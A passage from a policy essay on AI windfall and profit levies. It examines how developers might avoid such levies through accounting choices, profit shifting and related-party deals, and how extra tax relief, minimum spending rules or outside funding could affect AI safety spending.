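If the levy allowed a loss carry-forward, the effect would last for years. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 at $80 billion, again because of the notes, although the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Adding the third quarter's loss would exempt its next $103 billion of profit and cost the levy's recipients about $10 billion at a 10% rate. If the share price fell instead, a company with such notes would report a gain and might owe the levy in the middle of a crisis. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's notes already converted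 in practice, so its charges should not recur, but other developers may raise money in the same way.

Operating profit avoids this problem, as does a rule that ignores changes in the value of a company's own notes. The measure should still count pay in shares as a cost, so that developers can deduct that part of safety researchers' pay. The donation charge is harder to classify. If a company can deduct gifts to causes its employees choose, the levy's recipients bear part of the cost.

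### Revenue when a partner makes the sale

Revenue has no such charges, but companies can disagree about whose revenue it is. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). On some partner sales, OpenAI records only the share it keeps, which Semafor puts at 20 cents on the dollar. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* notes that both methods follow American accounting rules.

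A 3% levy on recorded revenue would therefore cost Anthropic 3 cents on a one-dollar sale and OpenAI 0.6 cents. Semafor reported that OpenAI's annual revenue would rise by up to $8 billion if it counted the full price. That would increase its levy by up to $240 million. Under the accounting rules, whether a developer counts the full price depends largely on whether it or the cloud provider controls the service and is responsible to the customer. A developer could rewrite its contracts to give that role to the cloud provider.

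So far, developers have wanted their revenue to look large. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of inflating its figures through its arrangements with Amazon and Google. A revenue levy would give both companies a reason to report less.

When partners share the revenue from a sale, it would be better to charge each of them 3% of the part it keeps than to define revenue as whatever the final customer pays and charge one company for all of it. On a $1 sale from which OpenAI kept 20 cents, a 3-cent levy owed by OpenAI alone would take 15% of its income from the sale. That would weaken its motive to sell a safer product about five times as much as an ordinary 3% levy would. If the partners split the levy, the government would still collect 3 cents, and each partner would keep 97%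 of its own share.

### The reliefs in American corporate tax

A profit levy charged on the taxable income that companies already report to the government would carry over every relief in the income tax. ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, from a think tank that campaigns for higher corporate taxes, gives these figures for 2025, when the official federal rate was 21%.

| Company | US profit | Federal tax as a share of profit | Largest tax break listed |
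|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9% | Lower rate on exports based on patents and software |
| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4% | Faster deductions for equipment |
| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4% | Faster deductions for equipment |
| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6% | Deductions for research |

Ramzanali reports that these four companies and the chip maker Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. But that year was unusual. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) explain in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* that a law passed in 2025 let large companies deduct research costs left over from earlier years. In a Fair Tax Foundation study cited by TechSpot, average tax rates over a decade were 19.6% for Amazon, 15.4% for Meta and 20.4% for Microsoft.

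A company can owe little tax under a well-designed profit levy, because immediate deductions for research and equipment are part of what makes the levy neutral. But a deduction for research a company has already finished can't encourage more of it, and a lower rate on exports is unrelated to costs. Microsoft's tax bill and research credit together suggest a taxable income of roughly $19 billion. A 10% levy on that would raise about $1.9 billion, compared with $10.1 billion if the levy used the profit Microsoft reported to investors.

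Wamhoff and Gardner describe another advantage of reported profit. Managers want investors to see high profits, so they have less reason to hide them. The United States already has a minimum tax of 15% on the reported profits of companies that average more than $1 billion a year. But Congress exempted fast deductions for equipment, and the tax seems to have had no effect on the companies Wamhoff and Gardner studied in 2025. Meta said the tax would cost it about $16 billion of its savings from the 2025 law. The Treasury then proposed a further exemption that might restore most of those savings.

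A tax on reported profit also gives companies a reason to report lower profits to investors. Congress briefly used reported profit in a minimum tax in the late 1980s. Dan Dhaliwal and Shiing-wu Wang found in 1992 that affected companies had lowered their reported profits, although later researchers questioned their statistics.

### Profits and royalties inside a group

A developer can also report its profit accurately but move it to a company that doesn't owe the levy. The simplest way is to have an affiliate make the sales. TechSpot reports that the Fair Tax Foundation criticises Amazon for recording much of its British income in low-tax Luxembourg. If a levy applies only above a threshold of $1 billion, a company with $3 billion of profit could avoid it without using another country, by splitting into three companies with $1 billion each.

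O'Keefe and colleagues would deal with profit shifting by measuring the profit of the whole group, wherever it arises. The clause would bind the parent company and cover its subsidiaries, so moving a dollar from one subsidiary to another would not change the profit measured. They add that a signatory that moved profits to escape the clause might breach its duty to perform the contract in good faith.

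Using group accounts is a strong defence against avoidance through ordinary subsidiaries, but these accounts fully include only companies that the parent controls. A developer could put its best model in a new company, keep 45% of the shares and give the rest to its own shareholders. The developer's accounts would then include only 45% of the new company's profit, even though the same people would own the whole company. A contract also generally binds only those who sign it. A safer clause would make the signatory owe money on the profits of any company that shares its main owners or uses its models, and would require each such company to sign.

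Royalties achieve the same thing less visibly. Suppose a developer transfers the rights to its model to an affiliate in a country with no corporate tax. Its British subsidiary sells $1 billion of services, pays the affiliate $900 million to use the model, and reports $100 million before its other costs. Apple once used arrangements of this kind, including the "Double Irish", to pay almost no tax on billions of dollars of profit, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

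Fees to affiliates remain common. *Big Tech Little Tax update June 2026* (2026) found that Uber's ride company in New Zealand pays well over 90% of its revenue to related companies as a service fee. Amazon's cloud company there paid almost NZ$1.25 billion to the rest of the group over five years, and just over NZ$10 million in tax. Some of this money presumably paid for real services, such as running the servers, so the fees don't measure how much profit was shifted.

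Tax authorities usually respond by asking what an unrelated company would have paid. For a leading AI model there may be no comparable sale. Courts may also disagree with the authorities. Michael West Media, a campaigning Australian outlet, reports that Australia's tax office recently lost royalty cases against Pepsi and Oracle. Developers that still make losses have an especially good opportunity, because they can transfer the rights before anyone can show how much those rights are worth. American tax law lets officials revise the price if later profits are much higher than expected, and a levy could copy that rule. Measuring the whole group's profit is simpler, because a royalty from one subsidiary to another cancels out.

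### Computing bought from an owner

Some developers belong to groups that also own data centres. If a levy covers only the AI business, the group can reduce it by having its cloud division charge the AI division more for computing. For example, if the AI division pays $6 billion for computing that would cost an outsider $5 billion, its profit falls by $1 billion and a 20% levy on that profit falls by $200 million. If safety experiments use a tenth of the computing, their recorded cost also rises from $500 million to $600 million, although the safety team gets no more computing.

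Group accounts remove the gain when one parent owns both divisions, but not when the supplier is a partner. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and distribute its models, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Such partners would not normally appear in a developer's group accounts.

A developer could overpay such a partner by $1 billion for computing, and the partner could return the money by overpaying by $1 billion for new shares in the developer. The first payment would reduce the developer's profit, but the second would not count as profit. At a 20% rate, the developer would avoid $200 million of the levy, which the two companies could share. Nothing suggests that Anthropic and its partners do this, and without a levy they have little reason to.

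A similar dispute arose over the television series *Bones*, whose stars and producers had a right to part of its profits. Fox licensed the show to its own network and to Hulu, a streaming service it partly owned. In 2019 an arbitrator found that Fox had charged the network and Hulu too little and awarded the stars and producers about $179 million, although a judge later struck out $128 million of punitive damages. The levy's rules could require AI developers to disclose every contract with a large shareholder, and could replace the contract prices with those the shareholder charges other customers. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem, because inflated costs don't reduce revenue.

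### Selling the model

A developer bound by a windfall clause might sell its best model to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this wouldn't pay. Suppose the model is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two thirds of its profits, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. The sale price also counts as profit, so the clause would take two thirds of that too. Shareholders would therefore lose from any sale below $3 trillion, and directors who agreed to one would breach their duty to them. The clause's beneficiaries should get at least as much from a sale as they would if the developer kept the model.

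The argument works for a constant rate, but the windfall function has rising rates. Suppose world output is $100 trillion, and a model has a 1% chance of earning $10 trillion in one year and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected value is $100 billion. If the windfall came, the company would owe about $1.8 trillion under the clause, so its expected payment is $18 billion. If it sells the model today for $100 billion, its profit is 0.1% of world output and it owes nothing. The sale therefore shifts an expected $18 billion from the beneficiaries to the shareholders.

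Directors would not be failing shareholders by making that sale, because shareholders would gain even at a price of $85 billion. The duty to get the best price may also be weaker at a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, which doesn't serve its shareholders alone.

The company could also escape the clause without selling the model, by putting it in a new company and giving the shares to its existing shareholders, who would lose nothing and might have no reason to sue. Letting the company transfer a model only if the recipient accepts the clause would prevent both. In the example, a buyer would then pay about $82 billion, and nobody would gain from the sale just by escaping the clause.

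### Dividends, bundles and padded costs

Paying dividends doesn't reduce a company's profit, but it can leave too little money to pay the levy. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a company may lawfully pay dividends only out of what remains after its debts, including a binding obligation under the clause. They accept that this protection fails if the obligation is not yet binding. A company that expects its first windfall next year may owe nothing today, so it could pay out most of its cash first. Quarterly payments and a limit on dividends as profits approach the threshold would reduce the risk. These measures would also leave more money for the victims of an accident, which would preserve some of the developer's incentive to avoid one.

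Bundling AI with other products makes it harder to apply a levy that covers only AI, because the AI's share of the income is open to dispute. In January 2025 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its personal Office subscription in the United States and raised the monthly price from $6.99 to $9.99. Microsoft had commercial reasons for doing this and no levy to avoid. Under a levy, the AI revenue might be the extra $3, but Microsoft could argue for less, since customers also got the other programs. A levy could value the AI at the price it sells for alone, or it could apply to the whole company's profit, as the windfall clause does. Applying it to the whole company would also charge profit unrelated to AI.

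When a company sells an AI assistant in a bundle with other programs, making the assistant safer may let it charge more for the bundle. If the company attributes the increase to the other programs, a revenue levy takes none of it, and the company has as much reason to make the assistant safer as it would without a levy.

Film studios are known for padding costs. The writer Art Buchwald had a contract for a share of the net profits of *Coming to America*, a 1988 comedy that took more than $280 million at the box office. Paramount said the film had made no net profit under the contract. A judge found parts of the studio's formula unconscionable, including flat percentages for overheads that were unrelated to what the studio had spent. Like Buchwald's contract, a windfall clause is a private agreement to share profits, so its wording matters as much as the accounting rules.

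Companies have less reason to waste money than to invent costs, because at a 20% rate the owners still bear 80% of any waste. Padding costs is worthwhile when the cost is fictitious, when the money returns to the owners through a related company, or when managers benefit from what it buys. The tax authority should therefore allow only actual costs and check payments to related companies, and the levy's rate should stay well below 100%.

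### How much profit moves, and the global minimum tax

The Windfall Trust, which grew out of the Future of Life Institute's project, cites research suggesting that companies shift about 40% of global corporate profits offshore, costing governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year. *The Missing Profits of Nations* by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, the best-known study behind such figures, estimates more narrowly that multinationals shift 36% of the profits they earn outside their home countries.

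*International Tax Justice for a Democratic Economy*, from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, estimates that the United States alone loses $100 billion to $200 billion a year to profit shifting. But elsewhere it describes that sum as what a 35% tax on the shifted profits would raise. At the present 21% rate, the same profits would yield $60 billion to $120 billion. All these estimates cover multinationals in general. AI developers that still make losses have little profit to shift, though they can already choose where to keep their models.

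Governments have tried to use a global minimum tax to reduce the reward for shifting profits. Wamhoff (2026), in *Resilient Federal Tax Policy*, says that 137 governments agreed on the plan in 2021 through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and that 65 are now putting it into effect. The tax aims to make corporate groups with revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they earn them.

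Suppose a group reports $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country can collect the missing 10%, or $100 million, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the group's home country should collect the money. If the home country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can charge the group more tax.

American groups are exempt from the second and third of these steps, the home-country and other-country rules, for financial years beginning in 2026 or later. They still owe domestic top-up taxes, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). The exemption comes from an agreement of January 5, 2026, which lets the American tax system operate alongside the global one (Government of Ireland, *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement*, 2026). It does not cover 2024 or 2025, according to Grant Thornton. No other country had the same status when the exemption took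 effect (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026).

The remaining rule can still raise money, but tax havens may collect it. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large receipts from the minimum tax, and asks whether countries will now compete for companies through incentives instead of low rates.

A 15% minimum tax reduces what a developer can save by reporting profits abroad but doesn't eliminate the saving, so a levy still needs to be measured on the whole group. Suppose a developer would owe 21% in income tax at home and another 20% under a levy. If it could report $1 billion of profit in a country that charged 15%, it would save $260 million, before any tax that its home country charges on foreign profits.

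PERI proposes a more thorough reform. Each country would tax a share of a multinational's worldwide profit, based on measures such as its employees, payroll or sales there. If sales were the only criterion, a developer with a tenth of its sales in France could owe French tax on a tenth of its profit, wherever it kept its model. The developer could still lower its tax by moving whatever the formula counted, though customers are harder to move than patents. If the formula counted employees or payroll, employing safety researchers would become more expensive in a country with a high levy.

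### A global tax that rises with profit

The Windfall Trust wants to create a progressive global corporate tax that builds on the OECD's work and charges the most profitable companies the highest rates. If OpenAI earned $100 billion, it might pay 30% or more while a small business paid 20%. Governments would jointly set the rules for the largest multinationals, and each country would choose its own rates for other companies.

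Part of the plan would change where companies pay tax. An earlier OECD proposal would let the countries where customers live tax a quarter of a large multinational's profit above a 10% margin. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 billion and profit of $30 billion. Those countries could tax $5 billion, a quarter of the $20 billion excess. If a tenth of the sales were in France, France could tax $500 million of profit. The Windfall Trust would gradually raise the quarter to up to half, which would double the profit France could tax to $1 billion. Total tax would stay the same, as the Trust expects, only if the countries charged equal rates.

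The other part would raise the 15% minimum, perhaps to 25%. The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that this would bring governments at least $400 billion more a year. A higher minimum would not by itself be progressive among large companies, because the same minimum rate would apply to a company with $1 billion of profit as to one with $100 billion. Wamhoff describes a more clearly progressive US plan from Kimberly Clausing, a tax professor and former Treasury official. The rate would stay at 21% on the first $100 million of taxable income, then rise to 25% up to $1 billion, 30% up to $10 billion and 35% above that. A developer with $20 billion of taxable income would owe about $6.4 billion, or 32%.

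Rising rates would again reward companies for postponing safety work until they reached a higher band. They would also encourage companies to split up, as the Windfall Trust acknowledges, so the tax would need the same group-wide accounts as a windfall clause. But a global tax would leave investors fewer untaxed rivals to invest in.

The Windfall Trust's proposal has little immediate prospect of success, because American objections have stalled the plan to tax profits where customers live, and American companies are exempt from most of the minimum tax. The Trust therefore presents the proposal as a long-term strategy. Nevertheless, Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that governments have asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing digital business.

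### What avoidance does to safety decisions

If a developer moves the same share of its income and its costs out of the levy's reach, the levy acts like one with a lower rate. The developer then spends less on safety out of conviction, but the same amount on safety to make money. In the earlier example, a 50% levy raised the safety budget to $196 million. If the developer could move half of its profit out of reach, the effective rate would be 25% and the budget would be only $160 million.

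Developers gain more, however, by moving income to where the levy is low and leaving costs where it is high. Let k be the share of income that escapes a levy at rate t, while safety costs remain fully deductible. A developer that cares only about money then spends until

[1 − (1 − k)t]b′(s) = 1 − t.

If the levy is 20% and half of the income escapes it, the developer needs only 89 cents back from its last dollar of safety spending. In the running example, its safety budget rises from $100 million to $127 million. If instead the levy applies to all of the income but the safety team works for an affiliate whose costs are not deductible, the budget falls to $64 million. The same calculation applies to research that makes models more capable, so avoidance that subsidises safety work may also subsidise research that creates new dangers.

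These incentives affect where a company employs its safety staff, or at least where it records their salaries. A deduction for $100 million of salaries is worth $41 million in a country where tax and levy together take 41%, and $15 million where they take 15%. The company would therefore prefer to charge the salaries to its subsidiary in the first country. It could do this by moving the staff, or by putting them in a separate company that bills the subsidiary for their work. A separate company might give researchers some independence, but also less access to new models and less say over releases. Nobody appears to have documented an AI developer reorganising its safety staff for this reason. A levy on the whole group's profit would remove the levy's part of the incentive, but differences in ordinary tax rates would remain.

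Avoidance could do more harm by separating a model's profits from the company that would have to pay for an accident. In the earlier example, a precaution was worth $100 million to a developer with $100 billion of assets to lose. Suppose the developer now sells its services through a subsidiary that pays out most of its revenue in royalties and has only $10 billion of assets. If courts hold only the subsidiary liable, the precaution is worth $10 million to the owners, so they will no longer pay its $80 million cost. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay, but victims can't count on it. A law that measures the levy on the whole group could also make the whole group liable for the harm its models cause.

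## Deciding whether safety spending gets special treatment

Under a profit levy, a developer can normally deduct its safety spending like any other cost. A legislature could favor safety work with an extra deduction or a credit against the levy. It could also require developers to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety, or use the levy's proceeds to fund safety research outside the companies.

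### What $100 of safety work costs the owners

At a 50% levy, deducting $100 of safety spending in the ordinary way saves a developer $50. A 150% deduction lets it subtract $150 from its profit instead, saving $75. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a deduction of that size for safety salaries. A credit reduces the levy itself, so a 25% credit saves $25 whatever the levy rate, on top of the ordinary deduction. The table shows what the owners still pay.

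| Treatment | 20% levy | 50% levy | Two-thirds levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deduction | $80 | $50 | $33 |
| 150% deduction | $70 | $25 | $0 |
| Ordinary deduction plus a 25% credit | $55 | $25 | $8 |
| Minimum share, for a developer below it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Minimum share, for a developer above it | $80 | $50 | $33 |
| Proceeds spent on outside research | $80 | $50 | $33 |

The zeros for the minimum share are based on the assumption that a developer must pay any shortfall to the government and can deduct that payment. The developer then loses the same amount whether or not it does the safety work, so the work costs it nothing extra.

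Waste starts well before the price of a project to the owners falls to zero, the point at which they have no reason to object to a useless one. At a 50% levy with a 150% deduction, a $100 programme that brings in $50 breaks even for the owners, who pay $25 after the deduction and keep $25 after the levy. In the running example, a developer that cares only about money spends $100 million with an ordinary deduction. With a 150% deduction, it spends $131 million at a 20% levy and $400 million at a 50% levy, and at a levy of two thirds, where the price reaches zero, it has no financial reason to stop.

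Some of that extra spending may be worthwhile. At 50%, the additional $300 million of work brings the developer only $200 million and reduces the levy by $150 million. Society gains if the work prevents more than $100 million of harm to outsiders.

Relief from different taxes also adds up. If relief from one tax reduces the net cost of $100 in safety spending to $25, deducting the same $100 from income taxed at 21% saves the developer another $21, leaving a net cost of $4. If the developer could also claim a 25% credit against its income tax, it would gain $21 for every $100 it spent.

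A revenue levy normally allows no deductions, so relief for safety spending has to take a different form. At a 3% rate, letting developers subtract safety costs from revenue would save them only $3 per $100 spent. That would still cancel the levy's effect on safety work done to increase sales, because the government would bear 3% of the cost and take 3% of the resulting sales. To encourage more safety work than there would be without a levy, a legislature would need a credit, since even a 150% deduction would save only $4.50 per $100.

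### Turning research credits towards safety

American companies already get tax credits for research. Eyal and Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), propose redesigning those credits to reward AI safety. Their plan has four parts:

- credits and faster deductions for safety research
- tax credits for people and businesses that buy AI products meeting safety standards
- tax penalties that escalate for developers that fall short, including repayment of earlier tax benefits after a serious safety failure
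- use of the penalty money for independent safety research.

The research credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Tax Credit, which rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. Doron Narotzki, reviewing the paper on TaxProf Blog, explains that AI safety research lacks the clear regulatory endpoints that drug research has. Eyal and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as testing models against attack, and refine them later. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour research on capability. But broad categories also make it easier to claim the credit for work other than safety research.

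The buyers' credit could reward safety measures that developers don't record as a cost. If customers got 10% back on certified models, a developer that earned certification by removing a dangerous capability could charge more for its model. The credit would work only for dangers that the certification standard covers, and it would also subsidise the use of AI.

Requiring developers to repay their credits after a serious failure makes the relief depend partly on harm. If a developer had received $500 million in credits, a precaution that cut the chance of such a failure by one percentage point would be worth an extra $5 million to it. This is small compared with the harm a disaster could do. The rule would also give the developer a reason to keep quiet about failures.

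The published version, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026), makes a political case for credits. It argues that the US government wants to win a race with China and resists regulation, and that a credit can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". Because a credit leaves capability research profitable, it does nothing to slow the race. In Li Gan's model, developers that did more safety research also sped up their capability research, which cancelled part of the benefit.

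*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a more specific formula, a 25% tax credit on a developer's safety and security spending above the previous year's level. The developer would have to publish its findings, with sensitive parts removed, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

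Paying only for increases avoids rewarding work that a company already does, but the baseline changes each year to match the previous year's spending. Under a 25% credit, a developer that raises its safety spending from $100 million to $200 million and keeps it there gets $25 million once. If its spending grows every year, each extra $100 earns it $25 now but reduces next year's credit by $25, a gain of only about $2 at 10% interest. A developer that alternates between $100 million and $300 million would collect $50 million every second year, while one that spends a steady $200 million would get nothing. A fixed baseline, such as average spending in the three years before the credit began, would avoid both problems.

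### Relabelling

Any extra relief for safety spending gives a developer a reason to misdescribe other costs as safety costs. At a 50% levy with a 150% deduction for safety spending, a developer that moves $100 million of ordinary research into its safety accounts saves $25 million without doing any new work. An ordinary deduction doesn't create this incentive, because a profit levy treats every deductible dollar alike.

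AI developers could often label ordinary product work as safety spending without lying. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and also to follow instructions better, which customers pay for. In Tsoy's model, safety investment means collecting more training data, and it never makes the AI less useful. A tax inspector could hardly call such a project mislabelled, even if the company would have paid for it anyway.

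Developers could relabel large sums of capability research as safety spending. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put capability budgets at tens to hundreds of times what developers spend on safety. At 50 times, a developer could double the safety spending it claims by relabelling 2% of its capability research.

Some of the best evidence on relabelling comes from China, where the InnoCom programme cuts the corporate tax rate to 15% for companies whose research spending reaches a set share of sales. From 2008 the ordinary rate was 25%, and the required share was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. Many companies reported just enough research spending to qualify. Large foreign-owned companies began to cluster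 at 3% only after they lost the low tax rates they had before 2008.

Chinese accounting rules count research as an administrative expense, which let Chen and colleagues look for relabelling. At each threshold, companies' other administrative expenses suddenly dropped. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they had to report. The researchers then fitted a model of companies' choices to the data and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research. Companies with poor research opportunities relabelled the most. But the programme also increased real research, by about 16% at the median company that responded to it.

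Some of the drop in administrative expenses may reflect better bookkeeping or a real shift of resources. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they assumed a quarter of the drop was genuine. Chinese manufacturers differ greatly from American AI laboratories, and the tax cut was unusual because one extra yuan of research spending could lower the tax rate on a company's whole profit. Still, factory research is probably easier to distinguish from administration than safety research is from capability research.

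Chen and colleagues also used their model to compare InnoCom with an ordinary research credit. Without relabelling, the credit would be a much cheaper way to get more real research. If companies relabelled as much as they did under InnoCom, the credit would cost more than InnoCom. In their model, the two schemes cost the same when relabelling was about 14% of reported research. Officials can examine the limited number of companies that apply to InnoCom, but a credit open to everyone leaves inspectors less time for each claim. A levy on AI would have few large payers, so officials could examine every claim, and a credit would be the better choice if they could keep relabelling low.

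Relief for work that a company would have done anyway is in effect a general subsidy, and may not make AI safer even if the developer receiving it is careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) found in a theoretical model that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often reduce it.

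### A minimum share and the insurers' 80/20 rule

A law could make developers spend a set share of their research budgets on safety, such as the one-third that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for. American health insurers have faced a similar rule since 2011. They must spend at least 80% of premiums from individuals and small employers on medical claims, and at least 85% of premiums from large employers. An insurer that collects $100 from individuals and pays $79 in claims has to give $1 back to its customers.

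Congress wanted the rule to lower premiums, but Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, found that it raised costs. They compared insurers that had been below the minimum with insurers that already met it. In their 2018 draft, which uses data from 2005 to 2013, claims in the individual market rose by 7% at insurers that had been below the minimum, and premiums hardly changed. The estimate for the group market was 2%, but it was imprecise.

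An insurer below the minimum had little reason to negotiate hospital bills down, because it had to pass the savings on to its customers. Administrative spending changed too little for relabelling to explain the result. Patients may have benefited, and Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase probably reduced their out-of-pocket costs.

A minimum share for AI safety would probably raise recorded spending too, but some of the increase might go on higher prices for the same work. A developer below the minimum would have no reason to look for cheaper computing for its safety experiments or to cancel one that wasn't producing useful results.

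Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research, including $1 billion on safety, and the law requires safety to make up at least 20% of the total. The developer could raise safety spending to $2.25 billion and keep other research at $9 billion. It could also relabel $1 billion of other research as safety without changing the work, or cut other research to $4 billion without doing any new safety work. A developer that only just met the minimum would have to add $1 of safety research for every $4 it added of other research, so the rule would make capability research more expensive, whereas a credit for safety work would not.

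A government could instead set a minimum level of safety and let developers decide how much to spend on reaching it. Developers that met the standard cheaply would keep the savings, giving them a reason to avoid waste. In Tsoy's model, such a minimum increases safety investment, though a strict one reduces profits and may drive the provider out of the market. This approach also requires measuring safety, which is difficult.

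### The relief in Britain's oil and gas levy

In May 2022 the British government added a 25% Energy Profits Levy to the 40% tax that oil and gas producers already paid. NSTA's *The Energy Profits Levy (EPL)* (2022), a guide from the industry's regulator, explains that companies could deduct an extra 80% of what they invested. When the levy rose to 35% in January 2023, the extra deduction fell to 29% for most investment but stayed at 80% for decarbonisation, such as running a power cable from the shore to a platform.

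A £100 investment cost a company only £9 after all reliefs, according to TaxWatch's *Investment allowances* (2023). TaxWatch, which campaigns on tax avoidance, warned that companies had little reason to control costs and might approve projects that made no commercial sense. Companies could deduct the cost at 91% while the levy lasted and pay 40% on the profits after it ended. The official forecaster raised its estimate of qualifying investment for 2023 to 2026 by £2.6 billion, to £19.6 billion. This suggests the forecaster expected the relief to work, but it does not show how much companies invested because of it.

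A new government raised the levy to 38% in November 2024 and abolished the 29% allowance. Ministers called the allowances "unjustifiably generous" in the UK government's *Changes to the Energy (Oil and Gas) Profits Levy*. The Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025), in *Energy*, told Parliament that the relief on £100 of investment is now £84.25. But the government kept an extra 66% deduction for decarbonisation (*Energy Profits Levy*, 2024), which is worth another £25 at a 38% rate. A company whose project qualifies for everything would therefore get back about £109 for every £100 spent.

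No single relief in this system exceeds 100%, but together they could, so anyone drafting a safety relief should add up every tax and relief that applies to the same spending and cap the total relief. An 80% cap, for example, would leave the owners paying at least $20 of every $100 spent.

The extra deduction for ordinary investment fell from 80% to 29% and then to nothing in two and a half years. A developer planning a ten-year safety programme could not count on a relief that changed so often. Changes to reliefs can matter more to investors than the levy's rate. Before the 2024 changes took effect, economists at the University of Aberdeen found that the planned cuts to allowances would reduce returns on new projects more than the higher rate would.

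The decarbonisation relief has lasted longer, perhaps partly because it covers things an inspector can see. AI has a few equivalents, such as secure hardware that protects a model from theft, but most safety research leaves only code, documents and a computing bill.

### Paying for research outside the company

A government could give the developer's own safety spending no special treatment and instead spend part of the levy on safety research at universities and independent institutes. The developer may then spend less on safety itself. In the running example, if the government paid for $60 million of the testing that the developer would have bought, the developer would spend only $40 million and the total would stay at $100 million. If the government instead paid for research on dangers to outsiders that the developer would have ignored, that research would not replace any of the developer's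 spending. Outside research that uncovered faults might even raise the developer's spending, because customers would expect the developer to fix them.

Britain's gambling industry offers a partial test. Until 2025 the regulator required operators to contribute to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm but could not set the amount. In its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), the UK government complained that many operators did not pay their fair share, and that people believed the industry influenced how charities used the money. A compulsory levy replaced the contributions in April 2025. Most operators pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what they keep after paying winners. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* reports that the levy raised just under £120 million in a year.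 Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

Much of this money replaced voluntary donations. The charity GambleAware received £49.5 million in donations from the industry in 2023/24, 94% of it from the four largest operators. Most of its funding then moved to the levy, and the charity announced that it would close by March 2026, according to Vixio's *GambleAware's Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* (2025). The levy raised about £70 million more than those donations, so roughly 40 pence of each pound replaced money that operators had already been giving. The true share may be higher, because operators could also give to other organisations.

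The government intended this replacement. The figures also cover only payments to outside bodies, so they don't show whether operators cut their own protections, such as staff who look for customers in trouble. The most likely parallel is that AI developers would stop making grants to outside safety researchers once they paid a levy for the same purpose. Developers' own safety teams would be harder to replace because they work on unreleased models that outsiders rarely see.

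The change also disrupted existing work. SBC News (2026) reports that the company Gamban closed a free service that helped people block gambling sites, because the new system would not fund a limited company. The government had told operators to keep contributing until the levy began, which protected total funding but did not guarantee money for every recipient. An AI levy could avoid some of this disruption by guaranteeing existing safety grants for a year or two.

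Gambling research received £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. Academics disagree about who should be eligible for it. In Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy*, the anthropologist Rebecca Cassidy says it is generally good practice to make researchers who have taken an industry's money wait five years before applying. In AI safety, such a rule would probably exclude many of the most experienced researchers, because they have worked for developers or accepted their grants. Requiring applicants to disclose those ties and barring them from judging their former employers' models would exclude less expertise.

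### Checking the claims

If a levy offers extra relief for safety spending, somebody has to check what developers claim. British officials long underestimated error and fraud in claims for research tax relief. The relief's cost rose from £3 billion in 2014–15 to £7.5 billion in 2022–23, according to *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024*, published by the tax authority, HMRC. HMRC had estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6% of the cost. After it began auditing random claims from smaller companies, it raised the estimate for 2020–21 to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, the accountants' body ICAEW reports. According to NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*, almost a third of the claims in one sample involved no qualifying research.

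Closer checking seems to have helped. HMRC doubled its compliance staff for the relief, and by 2024–25 its estimate of error and fraud was down to 5.9%, according to BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims*. With only a few AI developers to check, a tax authority could audit all of them every year. But its inspectors would have to decide whether research counted as safety research, which is harder than deciding whether it took place.

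A list of approved categories would make that decision easier if the categories were narrow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's list has eight categories, including AI governance, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. A developer might use these to claim for lawyers and interface designers it would have employed anyway. A shorter list would be easier to police, but developers would neglect useful work that wasn't on it, and officials would have to keep updating it.

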